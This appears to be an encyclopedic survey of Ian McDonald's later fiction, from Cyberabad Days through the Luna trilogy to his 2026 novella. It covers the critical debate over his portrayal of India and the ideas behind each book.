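*River of Gods* left McDonald with unused research and a good deal of untold history, including how India broke up. He put these into stories, collected as *Cyberabad Days* (2009). Many take place in Awadh, on the other side of the water war. In ActuSF's *Une interview de Ian McDonald (anglais)*, he described the collection as both a companion and a sequel to the novel, with a title that deliberately echoed the Arabian Nights. He wanted fairy tales in the style of a Mumbai film, with room for sentiment, big acting and dance routines. He called realism the "most pernicious of Western values", quite a change from his *Desolation Road* days, when he had wanted science fiction to aspire to it.

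Several of the stories follow from middle-class parents choosing sons so often that men outnumber women by four to one. In "An Eligible Boy", marriage has become something between a beauty contest and an auction, with the men on display. Rich families also buy genetic changes that let their children live twice as long but age half as fast. People call these children Brahmins, after the highest Hindu caste, and one of them narrates "Vishnu at the Cat Circus". In "Sanjeev and Robotwallah", a servant boy hero-worships the teenagers who fight the wars of separation by remote control. They dress like characters from Japanese cartoons and never risk their own lives. Dan Hartland, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, calls them "unhinged sociopaths".

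McDonald's story "The Little Goddess" (2005) came out of a trip to Nepal. Its narrator is a Kumari, a girl whom Nepalis worship as a living goddess until her first period. To bear the role, she learns to split her mind, keeping the goddess apart from herself. When she loses her divinity, she has no family or caste to return to. She ends up in a Delhi marriage market, where she isn't worth much despite the shortage of women. A Brahmin, a grown man in a child's body, takes an interest in her. Her divided mind, which had looked like an illness, becomes an advantage because it lets her live with aeais in her head. When Awadh signs the Hamilton Acts, she has to flee.

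In "The Djinn's Wife" (2006), a Delhi dancer called Esha marries A. J. Rao, an aeai who is a diplomat and a star of *Town and Country*. An elderly relative compares the match to marrying a Muslim or a Christian. The comparison is funny, but it also makes a serious point about the setting, because the family already has a category for unsuitable husbands and puts a computer program into it. The same Acts turn Rao into an outlaw overnight, and the story ends in what McDonald called a "Bollywood melodrama bloodbath".

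"The Little Goddess" was a Hugo finalist, and "The Djinn's Wife" won the 2007 Hugo for best novelette. Not long before, SFFWorld had asked McDonald whether he would prefer a Hugo or a New York Times bestseller. He chose the bestseller because it would reach people who didn't normally read science fiction.

### Had science fiction ignored India?

McDonald told SFFWorld that "India had never featured in SF". Later in the interview he said, more carefully, that as far as he knew nobody had tried anything on this scale that was about India as well as set there. He also liked to ask when anyone had ever seen an Indian on *Star Trek*. Khan, the villain of *The Wrath of Khan*, is a Sikh from northern India, but a Mexican actor played him.

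Other writers had set science fiction in India before McDonald's *River of Gods* (2004). Amitav Ghosh's *The Calcutta Chromosome* (1995), a novel about a secret history of malaria research in Calcutta, won the Arthur C. Clarke Award in 1997, so British science-fiction readers could easily have known about it. Also in 1997, Manjula Padmanabhan's science-fiction play *Harvest* won the Onassis Prize for theatre in Greece.

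India also had a much older tradition of science fiction. In *From Dune to Cyberabad* (2009), the critic Nilanjana Roy traces a healthy appetite for local science fiction back to the 1850s, especially in Bengal and Maharashtra. Early Bengali authors described journeys to Venus and respectful household robots. Premendra Mitra, one of the pioneers, wrote about giant ants that destroy the cities of Peru, Venezuela and Ecuador. Roy writes that McDonald was "returning a very old compliment" by setting his own books in India and Brazil.

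The narrower claim is easier to defend, because Ghosh's book is far smaller in scope than *River of Gods* and doesn't try to depict a whole future society. Hartland remembers that almost every review commented on the Indian setting because it was so novel, which suggests that McDonald had judged his British and American readers correctly. But he wasn't quite alone. He later discovered that the American writer Alan Dean Foster had been driving up from Mumbai, researching *Sagramanda*, just as McDonald was setting off down the Ganges.

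### An outsider's India

McDonald saw the difficulty of writing about somebody else's culture before he had written the book. "Serves me bloody right, then", he told Gevers. He had begun *King of Morning, Queen of Day* because an American had got Ireland wrong, and now he was the outsider.

Reviews in Indian newspapers were mostly favourable. Pradeep Sebastian of The Hindu had passed the novel over several times, assuming it was another lightweight book by a foreigner. When he read it, he called it "the most richly imaginative thriller about India". McDonald's American publisher quoted this in *India's National Newspaper on the River*, along with the Times of India's verdict, "Not bad for a firang", meaning a foreigner. Shenoy, "speaking as an Indian", thought McDonald had done his research. Roy found the future of *Cyberabad Days* "eerily plausible" and its mistakes minor, such as a reference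 to fields of dhal where masoor, a kind of lentil, would have been more accurate.

Outlook India's review, *Cyberabad Days*, was harsher. The reviewer found auto-rickshaws, slums, arranged marriages and "every other cliche of Indian life", and thought McDonald didn't care much about getting details right, but gave no examples of errors. Kriti's Book Log's *River of Gods by Ian McDonald* (2012) is more useful because it gives specifics. The blogger, who writes as an Indian reader, loved the science fiction but found the country "off-kilter". The blogger thought that caste was already fading from everyday talk, so it seemed strange for it to matter so much in 2047, and that India wouldn't split along those lines. The blogger also found the nearly right names and slang more unsettling than plainly wrong ones, and noted that Hindi words kept replacing ordinary English ones such as "alley".

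The same blogger objected to the novel's portrayal of a Hindu fundamentalist party as a major threat, since such parties did not seem to have much influence. The record supports McDonald here, as the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party led the government when he visited in 2003 and won an outright majority two years after the review. The complaint about vocabulary is harder to answer. Vector made a related one about "The Little Goddess" and "The Djinn's Wife", which italicize Indian words that their native narrators wouldn't find foreign.

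Some critics have questioned why *River of Gods* is set in India. One reader on Worlds Without End thought McDonald was respectful and had done a great deal of research, but found the setting mainly a gimmick and came away with the same preconceptions as before. Hartland describes McDonald's fiction as "about, but not of, India", unlike that of Vandana Singh, who grew up in New Delhi and reworks Indian myth as science fiction. He still admires *Cyberabad Days*, partly because McDonald seems aware of his own position. In "Kyle Meets the River", an American boy realises that he is an alien in India but still finds it very cool.

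In *Crossing the Border*, Suparno Banerjee (2016) argues that the books break with the Orientalism of mainstream Western science fiction, its habit of treating Asia as exotic and other. He finds flaws in them but thinks McDonald's empathy suits fiction that crosses borders. He also warns against relying too heavily on "native informants", local people whom an outsider treats as guarantors of authenticity. The reviews support this warning, since Shenoy and the Kriti blogger both judged the book from experience of India but reached opposite conclusions about its research.

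McDonald's replies vary in quality. He told Lightspeed that grumbles usually came from Westerners, which is true of some of them but doesn't answer Outlook's. He told SFFWorld about a long online argument over what right a Westerner had to write about India. He complained that the people involved hadn't read the book, and pointed out that he was the one still living in a British colony. The comparison with Northern Ireland may explain his sympathies, but he was still a visitor in Varanasi, and a British novelist could reach publishers in London and New York more easily than most Indian novelists could. He conceded that the argument had made him think about what he wrote, and said that India was "a big country" and that he didn't want to discourage Indian science-fiction writers.

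Those writers disagree about him. In a Strange Horizons round table in about 2013, Indrapramit Das classed *River of Gods* as a British science-fiction novel set in India. Shweta Narayan, without mentioning McDonald, found a noticeable exoticism in stories by people whose relation to the subcontinent is a coloniser's. But in the second part of the discussion, Swapna Kishore listed *River of Gods* beside *The Calcutta Chromosome* among the books that had shown her what fiction could do.

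Roy was more worried about the market. Explicitly Indian science fiction was harder to sell abroad than stories with a recognisably Western setting, and she hoped that McDonald's success might open the door "a crack wider". But a film producer who had bought the rights to *River of Gods* hinted to McDonald that his treatment of India was so thorough that nobody else would try it for a long time. This was too pessimistic, as by 2013 Samit Basu had sold *Turbulence*, a superhero novel with a nearly all-Indian cast and no pauses to explain India, to publishers in Britain and America.

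## What did McDonald write after River of Gods?

Within about a year of the American edition of *River of Gods*, McDonald told SFFWorld that he had finished his next novel, *Brasyl*, and was already reading about Turkey. He wanted above all to avoid writing a second *River of Gods*, but he kept its method. In each of the next two novels, he took a country that English-language science fiction had mostly ignored, gave it one new technology and followed the results through several characters.

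### *Brasyl* and *The Dervish House*

The technology in *Brasyl* (2007) is quantum computing, which McDonald links to the "many-worlds" theory that the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957. On this theory, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own universe. Some physicists think a quantum computer gets its speed by sharing a calculation among those universes. McDonald also lets people cross between them.

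The book has three stories set in different periods. In 1732, an Irish Jesuit travels up the Amazon to deal with a rogue priest. In Rio de Janeiro in 2006, a producer of trashy reality television hunts for the goalkeeper whom Brazilians blamed for losing the 1950 World Cup, while a woman who looks exactly like her wrecks her life. In São Paulo in the 2030s, a small-time hustler, Edson, falls for Fia, who works with illegal quantum computers. After she dies, he meets another Fia from a different universe.

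McDonald wrote one spin-off, "A Ghost Samba", about a man searching for a dead musician's unfinished album. The story draws on the idea that people can't experience their own deaths, so each of us always finds ourselves in a universe where we survive. He told Lightspeed that the problem with this appealing idea is that everyone ends up alone in a private universe where other people are only echoes.

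He found Brazil much harder to write about than India. At first he blamed the lack of material, telling SFFWorld that there were twelve times as many books on tiny, fashionable Cuba. He also said that India hits a visitor at the airport, whereas Brazil "creeps up on you", and it took him a year after his visit to appreciate how strange Brazil was. Still, he felt he had come out of the book thinking like a Brazilian.

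By the time he spoke to Lightspeed, McDonald was less sure that *Brasyl* had worked as well as the others. He also explained it differently, saying that a conservative society is easier and more fun to write about than a free and liberal one because it gives characters more to push against. That fits *River of Gods*, where Tal and Shaheen Badoor Khan are in danger partly because of who they are, but it fits *Brasyl* less well, because one of its stories is set in a slave-owning colony and another in a city under constant surveillance. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests instead that the plot of *Brasyl* may be too prominent.

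*The Dervish House* (2010) is set in Istanbul and deals with nanotechnology. It follows people who live or work in an old dervish house over five days in 2027. A bomb on a tram kills only the bomber, but one of the passengers starts seeing djinn. A boy with a dangerous heart condition investigates with his toy robots. An art dealer searches for a "mellified man", a corpse preserved in honey.

McDonald wanted to write about the nanotechnology people were likely to get, without magical machines that assemble anything. While reading about things that scale up and down, he visited a London exhibition of religious writing and saw some Jewish micrography. In the examples he described, a big Hebrew letter is made of smaller letters, which are made of even smaller ones. Micrography gave him a local picture of large things built from tiny ones, much as the Hindu gods had given him a picture of machine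 minds. He offered Lightspeed no equivalent for Brazil, and parallel universes would suit almost any country. This may explain his trouble finding an angle better than Brazilian liberalism does.

Turkey also let him write about colonialism, his usual subject, from the side of a former empire. He said people tend to think of colonialism as something white men did, but the Turks had run an empire for eight hundred years (it was closer to six hundred) and were still going through a painful decolonization of their own. He thought he might have vaguely insulted Atatürk, the founder of the republic, but a Turkish edition still came out in 2011. *Brasyl* was published in Brazil in 2015.

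*Brasyl* and *The Dervish House* both won the BSFA Award and were Hugo finalists. McDonald's literary agency also lists *Brasyl* as a nominee for the Nebula, the award given by the American science-fiction writers' association. *The Dervish House* made the Arthur C. Clarke shortlist and won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, a juried prize for the year's best science-fiction novel.

### Television and the Everness books

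In *Roundtable* (Burnham and Raven, 2011), a discussion for Locus, the critic Paul Graham Raven said that McDonald's treatment of the developing world as the frontier of change still felt new, and hoped that other writers would follow. But McDonald was about to move on to other subjects. He told Lightspeed that he needed to reinvent himself every ten years and that it was time to "kill off" the sequence of books set in India, Brazil and Turkey. In 2014 he told Locus that he didn't want to keep writing about the "developing economy of the year", however successful the books were, because he could feel himself getting trapped.

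McDonald wrote the Everness series for younger readers: *Planesrunner* (2011), *Be My Enemy* (2012) and *Empress of the Sun* (2014). Its hero is Everett Singh, a London boy whom McDonald named after Hugh Everett. Kidnappers seize the boy's father, a quantum physicist, who has left him an iPad app called the Infundibulum. They want the app because it maps every universe, whereas only ten have made contact with one another so far, more or less by trial and error.

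Everett escapes to a London with no oil. McDonald wanted airships, so he ruled out jet engines, then liquid fuel, and therefore oil. He had also read in New Scientist that an English scientist nearly discovered the electric motor in the 1780s, so he gave this world coal and very early electricity. The airship crew speak a version of Polari, the old secret slang of gay London. McDonald borrowed it because current slang would sound wrong within months and invented slang would not sound as if people really spoke it.

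The series was less of a break than he suggested, since he took the many-worlds theory straight from *Brasyl*. Locus readers voted the three books second, sixth and third in the magazine's young-adult category.

For much of this time McDonald also worked in television. An author biography at Powell's, the American bookseller, mentions his work in television and programme development and hints that it included reality shows. According to another, on the book site Margins, he spent sixteen years in television development. McDonald presumably drew on this work for the television producer in *Brasyl*.

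His best-known project was *Sesame Tree*, the Northern Irish version of *Sesame Street*. Sesame Workshop, the American producer, invited bids for the series, as it had in many other places it thought needed the programme's message. McDonald called this "paternalism with nice puppets". His company won the contract and designed its own muppets, which the Jim Henson workshop built.

### The Luna trilogy

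McDonald's next adult project was a family saga on the Moon. The Coode Street Podcast's *Episode 245* quotes his account of how it began. The critic Gary K. Wolfe had said on an earlier episode that he would love to see a new take on the moonbase story. While McDonald was thinking about this, television was showing a revival of *Dallas*, the American soap opera about oil millionaires. The revival wasn't very good, but it gave him his pitch, "Dallas on the moon".

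In *Luna: New Moon* (2015), five families called the Five Dragons control the industries that everyone else depends on. The Cortas, from Brazil, mine helium-3 for fusion reactors on Earth. The Mackenzies, from Australia, mine metals. The Asamoahs of Ghana grow the food, the Russian Vorontsovs run the transport, and the Chinese Suns deal in computing and solar power. Adriana Corta came to the Moon fifty years before the main story and built the family company, which her children now have to defend, chiefly against the Mackenzies. In a Gizmodo interview from about 2016, *Ian McDonald Explores What It Takes To Develop A Society*, McDonald said it was no coincidence that the chief villain's initials were RM, presumably a reference to Rupert Murdoch.

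McDonald devised the Moon's legal system after reading that Western science fiction tends to be economically liberal and socially conservative, or the reverse. He wondered what would make a society liberal in both ways, and his answer was to have no criminal or civil law, because nobody has any rights. There is only contract law, and everything is negotiable. People can arrange sex, marriage and gender as they like, but nobody has a duty to keep anyone else alive.

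People on this Moon pay for air, water, carbon and data, and a display in the eye shows how much of each they have left. Someone who loses a job may soon have to breathe less. Marriages are negotiated contracts, and a lawsuit can end in a fight between hired champions. The law has no crime of murder, so a killing leads to a claim for compensation or to revenge, and by the third book one assassin has the title Corporate Conflict Resolution Officer.

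McDonald traced all this to Margaret Thatcher's remark that there is no such thing as society, only individuals and families. He had started writing in the Thatcher years and decided to take the remark literally. The people on his Moon are "big on 'me'" and don't understand "we", except within a family. The plot has to be about families because people without rights need somebody strong to protect them, and only relatives might do it without a contract.

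The system is weak because a contract means little unless somebody can enforce it. The Five Dragons have most of the force as well as most of the money, so little restrains one that decides to destroy another. McDonald told Gizmodo that his Moon was not a very good example of how a society might develop. He had wanted as much backstabbing as a plausible setting would allow, and described his approach as "Godfather first". He said the Moon is managed like a big corporation and, with 1.7 million people, has fewer inhabitants than Walmart had employees.

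McDonald worked out daily life on the Moon by asking what people there would drink. He explained on the blog of Tor, his American publisher, that grapes and barley would waste scarce carbon, water and farmland, whereas people can distil spirits from almost anything. His Moon therefore has a cocktail culture. Martini glasses made him think of Audrey Hepburn, so his characters print themselves clothes in the style of 1950s Dior. A reader commented on the post that a martini needs vermouth, which is made from wine, and that factories able to synthesise convincing cotton and silk could presumably synthesise wine too. Both objections are good, but neither weakens the novel much.

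### A developing economy without a country

McDonald told Locus that he was still writing about developing economies and that this one just happened to be on the Moon. The description largely fits, since his Moon has a boom, fortunes made within one lifetime, immigrants from everywhere and many poor people. He also chose most of the powerful families from outside what he called "the usual suspects". A review in the LA Review of Books, which New Savanna's *When the periphery is central* (2019) quotes at length, lists some of what they have mixed together: Catholicism and Yoruba gods, bossa nova, Korean corporate structures and the Hawaiian calendar.

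They can't easily leave, either, because low gravity weakens their bones, and after about two years a return to Earth would kill them. McDonald called the Moon "a great equalizer", with no majority or minority cultures and no sense that some societies are more developed than others. That can only be true of nationality, since he told Gizmodo, when asked about the gap between rich and poor, that his model was London or Dubai.

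The comparison with the earlier books fails on history, because nobody lived on the Moon before the companies arrived. There is no older society for them to disrupt and no colonial past to argue about. These subjects had drawn McDonald to Kenya, India and Turkey, and he knew them from Northern Ireland. By his own rule about liberal societies, the Moon should have been harder to write than Brazil. He got round this by giving his characters the vacuum and the air bill to struggle against.

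The other common comparison was with Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), in which lunar colonists win their independence from Earth. McDonald chose not to reread it because he wanted to work from memory. He remembered interesting family relationships, a sermonising old man whose death he had cheered, and a ridiculously easy victory over Earth's soldiers. He saw the book as the American Revolution in space.

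Zeno Agency's *Ian McDonald's BOY, WITH ACCIDENTAL DINOSAUR Out in Three Weeks!* quotes reviews of *New Moon*. The extracts are all favourable, which is unsurprising because the agency represents McDonald. The Guardian's is the most useful because it addresses the argument with Heinlein. Its reviewer thought *Luna* undermined Heinlein's assumption that a frontier of strong families and weak laws would turn into an idealised small town, and wrote that a real one would be "much more The Sopranos than The Waltons". The LA Review of Books saw a portrait of present-day capitalism in the novel's universal debt and insecure work. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction is less enthusiastic. It finds the series "too baroque for effective Satire", though it admires how the story moves towards a dark climax. The glamour does blur the satire at times, since McDonald plainly enjoys describing the parties.

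McDonald had planned two books, but he had too much story, and the final conflict needed its own novel. *Luna: Wolf Moon* (2017) begins eighteen months after the first book's cliffhanger. In *Luna: Moon Rising* (2019), Lucas Corta has taken control of the Moon, and his sister Ariel, a lawyer, may be the only person who can stop him. *New Moon* won the Gaylactic Spectrum Award, for science fiction with positive gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender content, and the trilogy was a Hugo finalist for best series in 2020. All three volumes were finalists for the Prometheus Award, which a libertarian society gives, even though they show how badly a world without government treats the poor.

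McDonald's novella *The Menace from Farside* also appeared in 2019. Its narrator, Emer Corcoran, hates her name and prefers Cariad (Deighton, 2021). According to Tor Publishing Group, the European Science Fiction Society also named McDonald a Grand Master in 2019.

CBS optioned *New Moon* for television in August 2015, before the book was published, but more than ten years later no series has appeared. Shane Brennan, the creator of *NCIS: Los Angeles*, was to adapt it. McDonald had imagined the story as a television series from the start. He told Gizmodo that every company bidding for it had wanted a show that would reach beyond science-fiction fans, as *Game of Thrones* had reached beyond fantasy readers. He met the team at Paramount and had "absolute confidence" in them, but he had spent years in the business and also called it fickle.

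### From *Time Was* to dinosaurs

Between the second and third Luna novels, McDonald published *Time Was* (2018), a novella about a bookseller who finds a wartime love letter inside a book and begins to trace the two men, Tom and Ben, through time. He told Daryl Maxwell, in *Interview With an Author*, that it grew out of several songs, his grandfather's war in Egypt and a poster in Rome appealing for news of a missing poet and "possible time-traveler". It took four drafts, which he called a nightmare. In one version the lovers appeared only through letters and diaries, but he then decided to show how they met. *Time Was* won the BSFA Award for shorter fiction.

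*Hopeland* (2023) took far longer. McDonald was already reworking an outline when he spoke to Lightspeed, about eleven years before the book came out. Amon Brightbourne meets Raisa Hopeland during the London riots of 2011, where the story opens. Raisa's people are a kind of chosen family scattered around the world. Amon's people have built the Music, a water clock attached to bells and chimes that should play for a thousand years without finishing. McDonald had told de la Guardia that he was exploring the ideas of the Long Now Foundation, an American group that promotes long-term thinking, and the Music looks like a direct result. The story later moves to Iceland, Greenland and a Polynesia that climate change is flooding.

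In Pluralistic's *Ian McDonald's "Hopeland"*, Cory Doctorow finds the novel so good that he is almost angry at it. Briardene Books' *Hopeland by Ian McDonald* (2023) is more measured. The reviewer admires the writing about wild places but notices that McDonald hardly considers how governments might limit climate change; he assumes they won't do enough and shows small groups adapting. The reviewer finds the ending "a little too comforting", which makes a six-hundred-page book feel rather small. The objection seems fair, given how carefully McDonald followed politics through every level of society in *River of Gods*.

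In *The Wilding* (2024), he turned to horror and again set the story in Ireland. A young ranger called Lisa leads a group of schoolchildren and teachers into a huge rewilded peat bog, where they see wolves and older animals that have not yet been introduced. Something attacks their camp at night, and she has to get the survivors out while the bog distorts time and distance.

The novella *Boy, with Accidental Dinosaur* followed in February 2026. Publishers Weekly's *Boy, with Accidental Dinosaur* (2025) describes how Tif loses his job at a dinosaur rodeo in a ruined American Southwest after letting one of the animals loose. He agrees to take an ageing, mistreated carnotaur home to the Cretaceous and falls in with a disreputable circus that knows the way. The reviewer called the novella "faintly absurd in the best way". There is no sign yet of another book.
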